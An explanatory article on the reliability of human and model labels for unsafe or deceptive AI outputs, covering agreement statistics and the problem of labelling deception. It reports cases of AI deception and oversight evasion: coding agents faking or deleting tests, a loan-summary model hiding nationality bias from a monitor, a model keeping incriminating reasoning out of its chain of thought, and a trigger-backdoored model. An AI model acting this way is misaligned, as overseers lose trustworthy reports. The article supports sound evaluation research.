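# How reliably people and models label AI outputs as unsafe or deceptive

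## What labellers do and what partial understanding means

In AI safety, labelling means sorting the outputs of AI systems into categories such as unsafe, deceptive or harmless. An output can be one chatbot reply, a whole conversation or the log of a coding agent's actions. The labeller, a person or a model, reads the output and picks a category, usually using a guideline that defines the categories with written rules and examples. Training and evaluation both need a concrete substitute for the word "unsafe", and in practice they use a large collection of labels.

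Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons. Every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the replies. Much of the disagreement comes from boundary cases, which are outputs whose label depends on a detail of the category's definition. For example, a policy that prohibits offensive language may not make clear whether a history lesson can quote it.

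### Who assigns the labels, and where they go

Crowd workers, people who take short paid tasks online, supply many of the human labels. In DICES, a public dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and users trying to provoke it. Safety experts added their own labels. Companies also use longer-term contractors. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes a group who received an extra stipend for safety work, had access to mental-health support and could skip any item they found distressing.

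Specialist labellers are scarcer. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) used three experts with experience in safety evaluation or in labelling model outputs. They trained on the category definitions and then worked alone. Each saw the conversation, the reply and the relevant definition, but not the other experts' labels or an automated judge's verdict.

Models now do most labelling at scale. A guard classifier is a model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. According to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), Llama Guard 3 returns a verdict with the categories violated, while WildGuard judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply refuses. These classifiers define "unsafe" differently. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe when two out of three classifiers flag it, but one of the three, ShieldGemma, checks only for dangerous content,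 harassment, hate speech and sexual material. That list doesn't include leaks of private data, so a reply that leaks private data counts as unsafe only if both of the other classifiers flag it.

A model judge is a general language model prompted to assign a label. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), model judges check whether each reply breaks the company's policies, and the published safety score is the share of replies that pass.

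*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes the same labels being used to block harmful content in real time, build training data, measure model safety, and explain to customers what a filter detects. Labels can also shape a model directly, as when OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. A model trained this way can learn its labeller's misreadings.

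The main result of an evaluation is often a count of labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The card also warns against comparing its safety scores with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

### Partial understanding

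Partial understanding means applying a rule that matches the intended category on some cases and departs from it on others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) represents a reading of a concept as a function *f* that returns 1 for every text that counts as an instance and 0 for all others. The correct reading is *f\**. A labeller with partial understanding applies a different *f* that gives the same answers as *f\** over a large range of texts.

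Their example is a person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven). This person will correctly say that every limerick they see is not a haiku. Their mistake will show only when they judge a poem that the two rules classify differently.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a case of this kind. The model scored 0.868 on the hate-speech evaluation, against 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, but the grading had in effect treated any hateful text in a reply as a violation. That rule works for nearly everything in a hate-speech evaluation but fails on translation. Without OpenAI's follow-up, the lower score would have looked like a decline in the model.

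The GPT-5 card defines a deceptive reply as one that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A labeller might instead use a simpler rule, that a reply is deceptive if it contains a false statement. Both cover a coding agent that claims to have run tests it never ran. The simpler rule also covers an agent that misreads a log and reports the wrong figure in good faith, but it misses one that deletes the failing tests and then truthfully reports that every remaining test passes.

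### Three gaps behind a wrong label

A labeller may choose the wrong label because they don't know the rule, know it but misapply it, or lack a fact about the case. The wrong label looks the same whatever the cause, but each cause needs a different fix.

DICES contains a clear example of labellers not knowing the rule, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small set of logical rules to each person's labels, using features such as what the user asked for and how the model responded, and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. They found that some people marked a conversation unsafe whenever the *user* wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered well.

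Sometimes the policy has no rule that settles how to label a reply. For example, other DICES raters marked replies unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues grant that the raters had a point.

People can misapply a guideline even when it is complete. Berlin and Swanda, at Cisco, gave four people the same detailed documents they gave to language models; the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. They examined all 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models about the user's intent. The people had flagged death threats with no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, without working through the document's decision steps. They had also filed conversations under a neighbouring category, as if only one could apply. Berlin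 and Swanda attribute these errors to the limits of working memory, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

Models do the same thing. When GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, disagreed with the much larger Opus 4.6 under these guidelines, Nano over-flagged in 93% of cases, as judged against Opus rather than an expert. It matched harmful keywords and skipped the exclusions that followed them, so it treated a fictional character's name as a real victim's. Models can also recite a rule without applying it. Those that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, all from 2024 and early 2025, defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but then often failed to apply them.

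A labeller may understand a category perfectly and still mislabel an output because it lacks a relevant fact. OpenAI estimates how often its models fabricate facts by running automated labels over user conversations from which it has removed identifying details. The estimate rose for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suspects that removing those details caused some of the increase, though it had not confirmed this. This could happen if, for example, a user mentions their employer and the pipeline removes the name, so that a reply correctly repeating it looks like an invention.

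This gap especially affects deception labels, because they depend on what the model did or reasoned, and the reply may show neither. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. But chains of thought may be becoming less useful for this purpose, since GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Safety labels can also fail because of missing information. In some conversations about self-harm, no single message reveals the user's intent, so a labeller who sees only the last exchange lacks the context needed to recognise it.

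A careless labeller, unlike one with partial understanding, knows the rule and has the facts but is not paying attention. Their errors should therefore scatter across easy and hard items, and change if they labelled the same item again. Partial understanding produces consistent errors, such as mislabelling every poem with an eight-syllable middle line in the same direction. A majority vote tends to cancel out scattered errors, but not a misreading that most labellers share.

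The contrast is less clear with models. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge that example. GPT-4o contradicted itself often enough to score 0.64 on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing. Newer models can also be inconsistent. Berlin and Swanda warn that on borderline cases the same model with the same guideline can return different labels on different runs, though they did not measure how often.

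Disagreement about values is harder to separate from misunderstanding. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters as a group considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The two groups may both have understood the conversation. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar split among specialists who judged the safety of mental-health chatbots, and attributes it to different clinical philosophies that averaging the ratings cannot resolve. Demographic group only roughly predicts such splits. A rater's own moral values predict safety labels better, according to earlier work reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026).

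A vague rule can be hard to tell apart from a clash of values, because clarifying the rule often means choosing a side. A developer is entitled to choose, and a clear guideline then establishes which label the developer wants. A labeller who objects to the choice may still understand it.

### Scoring a labeller

Labellers are scored against reference labels, which are the labels someone has decided to count as correct. The quality of these labels varies a great deal. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tests model judges on conversations with AI companions, one trained person labelled 2,123 conversations, looked at the labels six language models had given them, and then chose the final labels. Checking the models' labels may well have caught mistakes, but it may also have pulled the reference labels towards the answers of models much like the ones the benchmark tests. *Who Judges the Judges?*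 (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, has a third reference label, "disputed", and leaves out disputed items when it calculates how well classifiers detect unsafe replies. This is defensible, but it means the scores describe performance only on cases that have a settled answer.

Suppose now that the reference labels are right. A labeller goes through 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are deceptive and 950 honest, with these results:

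| | Labelled deceptive | Labelled honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly deceptive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly honest | 57 | 893 | 950 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix, and it gives the usual rates. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are deceptive (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Sensitivity is the share of deceptive outputs that the labeller flags (40 of 50, or 0.80). Specificity is the share of honest outputs that the labeller does not flag (893 of 950, or 0.94). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are deceptive (40 of 97, or 41%).

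Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 933 in 1,000, or 93.3%. A labeller who called every output honest would score higher, at 95%, while catching no deception. When a category is rare, accuracy mostly measures how well the labeller labels the outputs outside it.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If half of 1,000 outputs are deceptive, a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.94 catches 400 and wrongly flags 30, for a precision of 93%. Violations are much rarer in real traffic. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would be marked as potential harassment violations. If that were the true prevalence, the same labeller would raise about 135 flags for every violation it caught, a precision of less than 1%.

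A published precision therefore means little without knowing the mix of cases it was measured on. OpenAI tested a monitor that reads chains of thought for signs of deception. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall (another word for sensitivity) at 84%, but didn't state the proportion of each type. If half the conversations had been deceptive, those figures would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about a fifth of the honest ones. Yet on production traffic it flagged only about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model. Either the test set was mostly honest or the monitor behaved differently on it, and in both cases the 81% may not hold in production.

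The share of flagged outputs is also a poor estimate of prevalence. In the example the labeller flags 9.7% of outputs when 5% are deceptive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation, which in the terms used here reads:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

With the example's numbers, that is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.097. The two kinds of error can cancel only by chance, as they would for this labeller if the prevalence were about 23%.

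All of this assumed correct reference labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when those labels come from fallible people, a model judge's measured sensitivity describes its agreement with those people, not its accuracy. Labellers can agree and still be wrong. For example, two who both believe that every false statement is deceptive can agree on every item and mislabel every honest mistake. Chance alone also produces high agreement when a category is rare. Two labellers who each flagged a random 5% of outputs would agree on 90.5% of them. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the two labelling rates would produce by chance.

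High agreement is thus weaker evidence than it appears. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, three experts gave identical labels in 97.88% of cases before any discussion, which shows that they read the definitions the same way. Berlin and Swanda found that three language models agreed unanimously more often than three people using the same guideline. For non-violent crime, the models disagreed on 84 conversations per 1,000 and the people on 301. But models can share a bias, so Berlin and Swanda chose models from different vendors.

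Low agreement can also mislead. When OpenAI had people check its automated grader of factual claims, they agreed with it only 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. Tuning the grader to match people more closely would probably have made it worse.

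## Measuring agreement between labellers

When two labellers sort the same outputs into harmful and safe, each output falls into one of four groups: both call it harmful (*a*), only the first does (*b*), only the second does (*c*), or neither does (*d*). The usual measures of agreement all combine the number of outputs in each group, but they can suggest very different levels of agreement for the same labels.

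Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested whether harmful prompts lead to harmful replies. They collected 41,944 replies from seven models, and a model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled each one by whether it complied with a malicious intent. As a check, two people labelled 1,050 replies, 150 from each model. Human 1 marked 161 as harmful, Human 2 marked 103, and their labels matched on 92.57% of the replies.

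Mishra and colleagues do not print the four counts, but these figures determine them. A match rate of 92.57% means 972 matching labels and 78 mismatches. Since Human 1 flagged 58 more replies than Human 2, the mismatches must split 68 to 10, which leaves 93 replies that both flagged. The reconstructed table is:

| | Human 2: harmful | Human 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
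| Human 1: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

It gives these values:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, *pₒ* | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | 92.57% |
| Cohen's kappa | (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) | 0.664 |
| PABAK | 2*pₒ* − 1 | 0.851 |
| Positive agreement | 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | 70% |
| Negative agreement | 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*) | 96% |

Here *N* is the number of outputs, and *pₑ* is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each labeller uses each label:

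*pₑ* = [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)] / *N*²

The kappa and PABAK are the same as the published ones, which confirms the reconstruction.

Raw agreement is high mostly because neither person flagged 879 of the replies. Two people who flagged replies at random, at the same rates as Human 1 and Human 2, would still agree on 77.9% of all replies. The largest possible improvement on chance is therefore 22.1 percentage points, and Human 1 and Human 2 achieved 14.7. Kappa is the achieved improvement divided by the largest possible one, which is 0.664.

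Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) uses the same formula as kappa but fixes chance agreement at one half, so it is just raw agreement on another scale. The two labellers mentioned earlier, who each flag a random 5% of outputs, would have a kappa of zero but a PABAK of 0.81. *Concordance between Self-Reports and Medicare Claims* calls PABAK uninformative on its own. In *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009) compared the diagnoses that coders had entered for 4,008 hospital stays with those that reviewers found by reading the full charts. For weight loss, PABAK was 0.93 even though positive agreement was only 0.21.

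Positive agreement (in full, positive specific agreement) leaves out the outputs that both labellers called safe. Human 1 and Human 2 gave 264 harmful labels between them, and 186 of those had a match, so their positive agreement is 70%. This measure equals the F1 score, a common summary of precision and sensitivity. *BioCause* notes that the F-score between two annotators is the same whichever of them counts as correct. If Human 1 is the reference, Human 2 has a sensitivity of 58% and a precision of 90%, and the two figures swap if Human 2 is the reference. For anyone who wants harmful replies caught, the 70% is the most useful number in the table. But it isn't corrected for chance, so Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the four counts alongside kappa and the two specific agreements.

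### How the sample changes the result

Suppose two labellers each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.94, like the labeller in the earlier example, and make their errors independently. Their agreement depends on what they label:

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 0.56 | 75% |
| 5% | 88% | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 89% | 0.05 | 11% |

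The labellers are equally competent in every row. As the category becomes rarer, false alarms make up more of their flags, and two people rarely raise the same false alarm. Raw agreement still rises because there are more honest outputs for both to pass.

High agreement with low kappa is known as the kappa paradox. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, illustrate it with two vets who decided from an eye examination whether each of 60 dogs was fit to breed. For the left eyes, the vets agreed on 53 dogs (52 fit and one unfit), and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the data so that the 53 agreements split 27 to 26, and kept the seven disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

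Researchers disagree about whether kappa suits imbalanced labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa because it works well with them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media posts, considers kappa heavily deflated by imbalance and adds Gwet's AC1 as an alternative. Both are partly right, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but its values aren't comparable between samples with different prevalence. AC1 doesn't solve the problem, because it corrects very little for chance when one label dominates. The two labellers who flag a random 5% would score about 0.90, almost the same as Human 1 and Human 2.

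The choice of sample therefore matters as much as the choice of formula. People checked 1,050 replies, and the judge marked 163 of these (15.5%) as harmful, compared with 3.66% of the whole collection. A simple random sample would have contained about 38 such replies, so the sample must have favoured them. Another comparison in the same paper suggests how much the sample can affect kappa. The prompts had their own labels, malicious or benign, and the kappa between those labels and the judge's verdicts on the replies was 0.27 in the checked sample but 0.06 in the whole collection. The kappa of 0.664 between the two people might also be lower on typical replies.

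Balancing the sample can hide errors as well as raise kappa. For heart attacks, Chen and colleagues found a kappa of 0.71 in their random sample. They then made a balanced sample from the 336 stays that coders had labelled as heart attacks and 336 that they hadn't. Kappa rose to 0.88, and positive agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.94. But the coders had missed about 197 heart attacks in the full sample, and only about 20 of those were in the balanced one, because it included so few of the stays that coders hadn't labelled as heart attacks. A test set made half of outputs that a classifier flagged and half of outputs it didn't would likewise leave out most of the classifier's misses.

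Items chosen for being borderline should divide labellers more than typical ones. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether a phone-operating agent's output was safe, unsafe or no use at all. On 158 representative outputs, they agreed 86.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.781. On 40 borderline outputs, the figures were 85.0% and 0.748. With so few borderline items, the 95% confidence interval for their kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so the real drop in agreement could be large, or there could be none.

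A random sample shows how often labellers will agree in ordinary use, but it may contain only a few positive cases of a rare category. Oversampling suspect outputs solves this problem, as long as researchers publish the mix of outputs with the result. Agreement on one kind of output may not carry over to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model judges, which usually agree well with people on fixed test sets, did only slightly better than chance when labelling outputs produced by adversarial attacks.

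### Zero and negative values

Kappa is zero when labellers agree exactly as often as chance predicts. This happens whenever one of them gives every output the same label, as an annotator did on some subsets in *Move Fast and Mend Things*.

A negative kappa means that labellers agree less often than chance predicts. When both labels are common, this requires systematic disagreement, such as two people applying contrary rules. When the category is rare, it can happen just because the labellers' few flags don't overlap. If two labellers each flag 10 outputs in 1,000 and have no flags in common, they agree on 98% of the outputs, but chance predicts 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01.

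*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports values like this. A model judge and human annotators had kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation, compared with 0.85 on a measure of file reading. The paper attributes the low values to the kappa paradox. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the judge is reliable. With two labels, kappa is negative only when *a* × *d* is smaller than *b* × *c*, so when *d* is very large, *a* has to be zero or close to it. The judge and the annotators therefore had almost no flags in common. Either the judge cannot recognise these violations, or the sample contained too few of them to tell whether it can. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives a similar explanation for its own low kappas. Three language models answered "false" almost every time on one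 question but did not agree on the exceptions.

Other coefficients can fall below zero too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* reports −0.203 among its three psychiatrists on one factor.

### More labellers and graded scales

Cohen's kappa suits only designs in which the same two labellers sort every item into unordered categories. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sets out which coefficients suit other designs.

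Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more labellers. It requires the same number of labels for every item, but different people can label different items. It averages the agreement over all pairs of labels on each item and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. For Human 1, Human 2 and the model judge, it is 0.72.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 17 people rate 2,904 replies from four models on a five-point scale of harm. They collected 47,408 ratings, about 2,000 fewer than if everyone had rated every reply. Alpha was about 0.80 overall but lower for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Van Doren and Ford attribute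 to that model's many refusals. This is probably the prevalence effect again, because when nearly every rating is "not at all harmful", the disagreement expected by chance is small, and even a few disagreements can lower alpha considerably.

When only two people use an ordered scale, weighted kappa also accounts for the size of each disagreement. Like ordinary kappa, it can be low even when the raters mostly agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for one quality of legal summaries, although the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

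The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical scores. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. An ICC can describe one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores, and it is always higher for the average. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports an ICC for the overall score of 0.57 for a single rater and 0.73 for the mean of two. The single-rater figure is the relevant one for a team that will have one person score each output. The raters in the study also agreed more on which consultations were better than on what scores to give them, which may be enough to compare two models but not to enforce a pass mark.

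Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He picked the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the share across the field may differ.

### Verbal bands, intervals and discussion

Researchers often describe a kappa value with a word such as "moderate". On the most popular scale, by Landis and Koch, values above 0.41 are moderate and those above 0.61 are substantial. Kowalska and colleagues describe such cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary, and show that the kappa of 0.18 for the left eyes counts as "slight" on one published scale and "poor" on two others. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* gives 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and adds that the threshold in many texts is 0.80. Caban argues that the Landis and Koch scale has no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes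 minimum alphas of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. These minimums are also conventions, and prevalence is a problem for any fixed cut-off. If prevalence changed, the two hypothetical labellers above would go from "moderate" to "slight" without changing how they label.

A band such as "substantial" can also make frequent disagreement sound acceptable. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) had disability experts label AI-generated images that might misrepresent people who are blind or have dwarfism. On a random sample of 100 images, kappa was 0.65 for the blindness guideline and 0.97 for the dwarfism guideline. Xu and colleagues called this "substantial to near-perfect" and had a single expert label each image in the full set. If the experts flagged about a third of the images in the sample, as they did in the full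 set, a kappa of 0.65 means they disagreed on about 15 images in 100. An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, three model judges had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 against a human consensus, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Every kappa is also an estimate from a limited sample. Even with 1,050 items, a standard formula gives the kappa of 0.664 between Human 1 and Human 2 a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.73, which includes both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. The formula assumes that the items are independent, but they may not be, since all seven models answered the same prompts and two replies to one prompt could be hard to label for the same reason. Tang and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole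 cases to keep related outputs together.

A team should measure agreement on the labels people gave independently, before any discussion. Both *Move Fast and Mend Things* and Tang and colleagues report it this way. Once two labellers have discussed their differences and settled on common answers, they agree on 100% of the items by construction. If Human 1 and Human 2 had done this, kappa would have been 1, though both might still label new replies exactly as before. The settled labels may well be more accurate, and a team can use them as reference labels.

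### What high and low agreement can mean

Labellers can agree and all be wrong. In a study by Xu and colleagues, general-purpose safety detectors, including LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, labelled all 2,400 images safe. Experts using guidelines written for two communities found harm in 32.2% of one set of images and 37.5% of the other. The detectors agreed because the rules they had learned covered neither kind of harm. Kappa is undefined here, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

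Adding a third labeller doesn't settle who is right. The model judge matched Human 1 on 95.43% of replies, with a kappa of 0.825, and agreed with Human 1 more than Human 2 did. That makes it a good stand-in for Human 1, but Human 1 may have been wrong. The three labellers were not unanimous on 102 replies. Their pairwise agreement rates imply that Human 2 disagreed with the other two on 54 of these, and Human 1 and the judge on 24 each. A majority vote would overrule Human 2 on all 54, and would be wrong each time if Human 2 was applying the rule correctly.

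Low agreement can come from carelessness, a vague rule or different values, and the coefficient can be the same in each case. The pattern of disagreements is more informative. Random slips should go in both directions, but 68 of the 78 disagreements between Human 1 and Human 2 were over replies that only Human 1 flagged. Because Human 1 flagged 161 replies in total and Human 2 flagged 103, they had to disagree on at least 58, and their kappa could not have exceeded 0.75. Mishra and colleagues call Human 2 stricter, meaning slower to label a reply harmful. That suggests that the two drew the line in different places, although someone who skimmed the replies and marked most of them safe would produce a similar pattern. Asking Human 2 to label the 68 replies again and give reasons would help distinguish between these explanations.

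Labellers can also disagree because they follow different instructions. In the hospital records, the kappa for weight loss was only 0.19, but the coders may have followed their rules correctly. Chen and colleagues explain that under the coding rules, coders should leave out weight loss even when the chart mentions it, because it may not affect the patient's treatment or length of stay.

Labellers may disagree because a rule is vague or because their values differ. To find out which, a team can clarify the rule, have the labellers work independently on new items, and see which disagreements remain. The clearer rule should reduce disagreements caused by vagueness, but those about values may persist unless the labellers are willing to apply a rule they would not have chosen.

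## Deciding what counts as deceptive

A labeller can usually tell whether a reply contains instructions for making a weapon just by reading it. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believed and was trying to do. A false statement can be a lie, an honest mistake or a line of fiction, and the text may be identical in all three cases.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A chatbot that flatters its users may also mislead them, but developers can measure flattery and train the model to do less of it. A model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever developers are measuring its behavior, so researchers want detectors that don't depend on seeing it misbehave. Smith and colleagues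 argue that researchers don't yet have what they need to test such a detector, which is a set of examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour. Beliefs, goals and actions are linked, so knowing two of them helps an observer work out the third. Biologists can guess that an animal wants food or safety, and so can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and in a text-only conversation its statements are its only actions. Someone who says that a shop is closed and then walks there to buy milk reveals that they think it is open. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there is no separate action to compare with its statements, so it may not be clear which one it believes.

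### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

Smith and colleagues adapt three levels of deception from research on animals. In passive deception, something misleads by its appearance and cannot stop doing so, as when a stick insect looks like a twig. Conditioned deception is an instinctive or learned response to a cue. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog with no idea what its owner thinks may whine at the door because whining has previously got it into the garden. Tactical deception, the only level that counts as strategic, is an action taken because of its effect on someone else's beliefs, such as a bluff in poker.

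Conditioned and tactical deception are often hard to tell apart. One clue is whether the behaviour continues after it stops working. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It answers other users correctly, but it has probably learned a response to a name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

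Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decided whether to grant the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which passed on the information without triggering the penalty. It might have planned this or just picked up a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but a labeller couldn't tell which it was from the summaries.

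The distinction matters when building a test set because a detector could do well on a set made mostly of trained reflexes and still miss a model that plans to deceive, and the reverse is also possible.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Chatbots are usually trained to be honest, so researchers often get them to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a thriller, describing its rigid posture and racing adrenaline before assuring the president that all was well. Under MASK's procedure, this answer counts as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that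 the model was trying to fool anyone. It may have been playing a role, like an actor who says false things to an audience that knows he is acting.

Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether prompts from MASK looked like prompts the models would receive in real use. All except Gemma 3 found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that the author of a MASK prompt was an AI safety researcher. But a model asked whether a prompt is realistic may become suspicious only because it was asked, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment doesn't show how realistic Gemini found the scenario while it was playing the agent.

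A model may also say something false because it is trying to follow instructions. In an early version of another dataset, the model was given a multiple-choice question about viruses, told that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and required to reply with a single letter. A wrong letter from a model that knew the answer would look like a deliberate lie. But Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that it was caught between refusing and obeying the one-letter rule. They also consider that Gemma may have been trying to deceive the user but couldn't stop itself from adding a disclaimer.

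Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. A labeller who knows that the model is Gemini would call its claim to be Qwen a lie. But Gemini kept to the claim under ordinary questioning, and gave it up only when faced with convincing evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. In contrast, it nearly always dropped the MASK roles when asked to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its answer honest. This is plausible but hard to confirm by questioning, because a model committed to a lie would also keep to its claim.

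### Substitutes for intent

Because intent is so hard to establish, researchers usually label something else.

One option is to label known falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, so researchers can collect more examples. The rule correctly leaves out honest mistakes, but it misses deception that uses only true statements, as in the earlier example of the coding agent that deleted the failing tests. Labellers also still have to decide whether the model believed the statement, whether the prompt changed that belief, and whether a line of dialogue in a story can count as a falsehood.

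Researchers can try to measure what a model believes by asking it. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) showed models their own earlier answers in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. On MASK prompts that hadn't requested a false answer, Qwen3-32B gave an average probability of 0.16 to answers that a monitor had flagged as deceptive and 0.77 to the others. The gap was smaller for GLM-4.7-Flash on another benchmark (0.56 against 0.81). Some models trained to answer falsely in response to a trigger gave their false answers high ratings. A low rating is therefore some evidence that the model knew its answer was false, but a high rating doesn't rule that out. The ratings are also self-reports, which a deceptive model could fake.

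A second substitute is the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for the models they had in 2025, because those models needed written reasoning to carry out complicated plans. But if a model deceives without writing about it, the output gets labelled honest. A detector might respond only to words about deceiving, and testing it on these labels wouldn't reveal that it misses silent deception. Future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or write it in a form that monitors can't read.

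The source of the reasoning also matters. Some researchers use a model's chain of thought, while others ask the model to fill in a field called "thought" as part of its reply. A thought written on request is more like a statement to the researcher, so the model may tailor it to that reader.

Researchers can also change one detail of a scenario, such as what the user already knows or whether a lie would achieve anything, and see whether the model's answer changes. Of all the substitutes, this test comes closest to the definition of strategic deception, because a tactical deceiver should respond to what its target believes. But one label may require many runs, and it describes how the model tends to behave, which may not explain a particular reply. Changing the prompt can also change the model's beliefs or start a new role-play. Coding agents give researchers more to observe, since their actions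 can contradict their reports, but there are also more possible innocent explanations for those actions.

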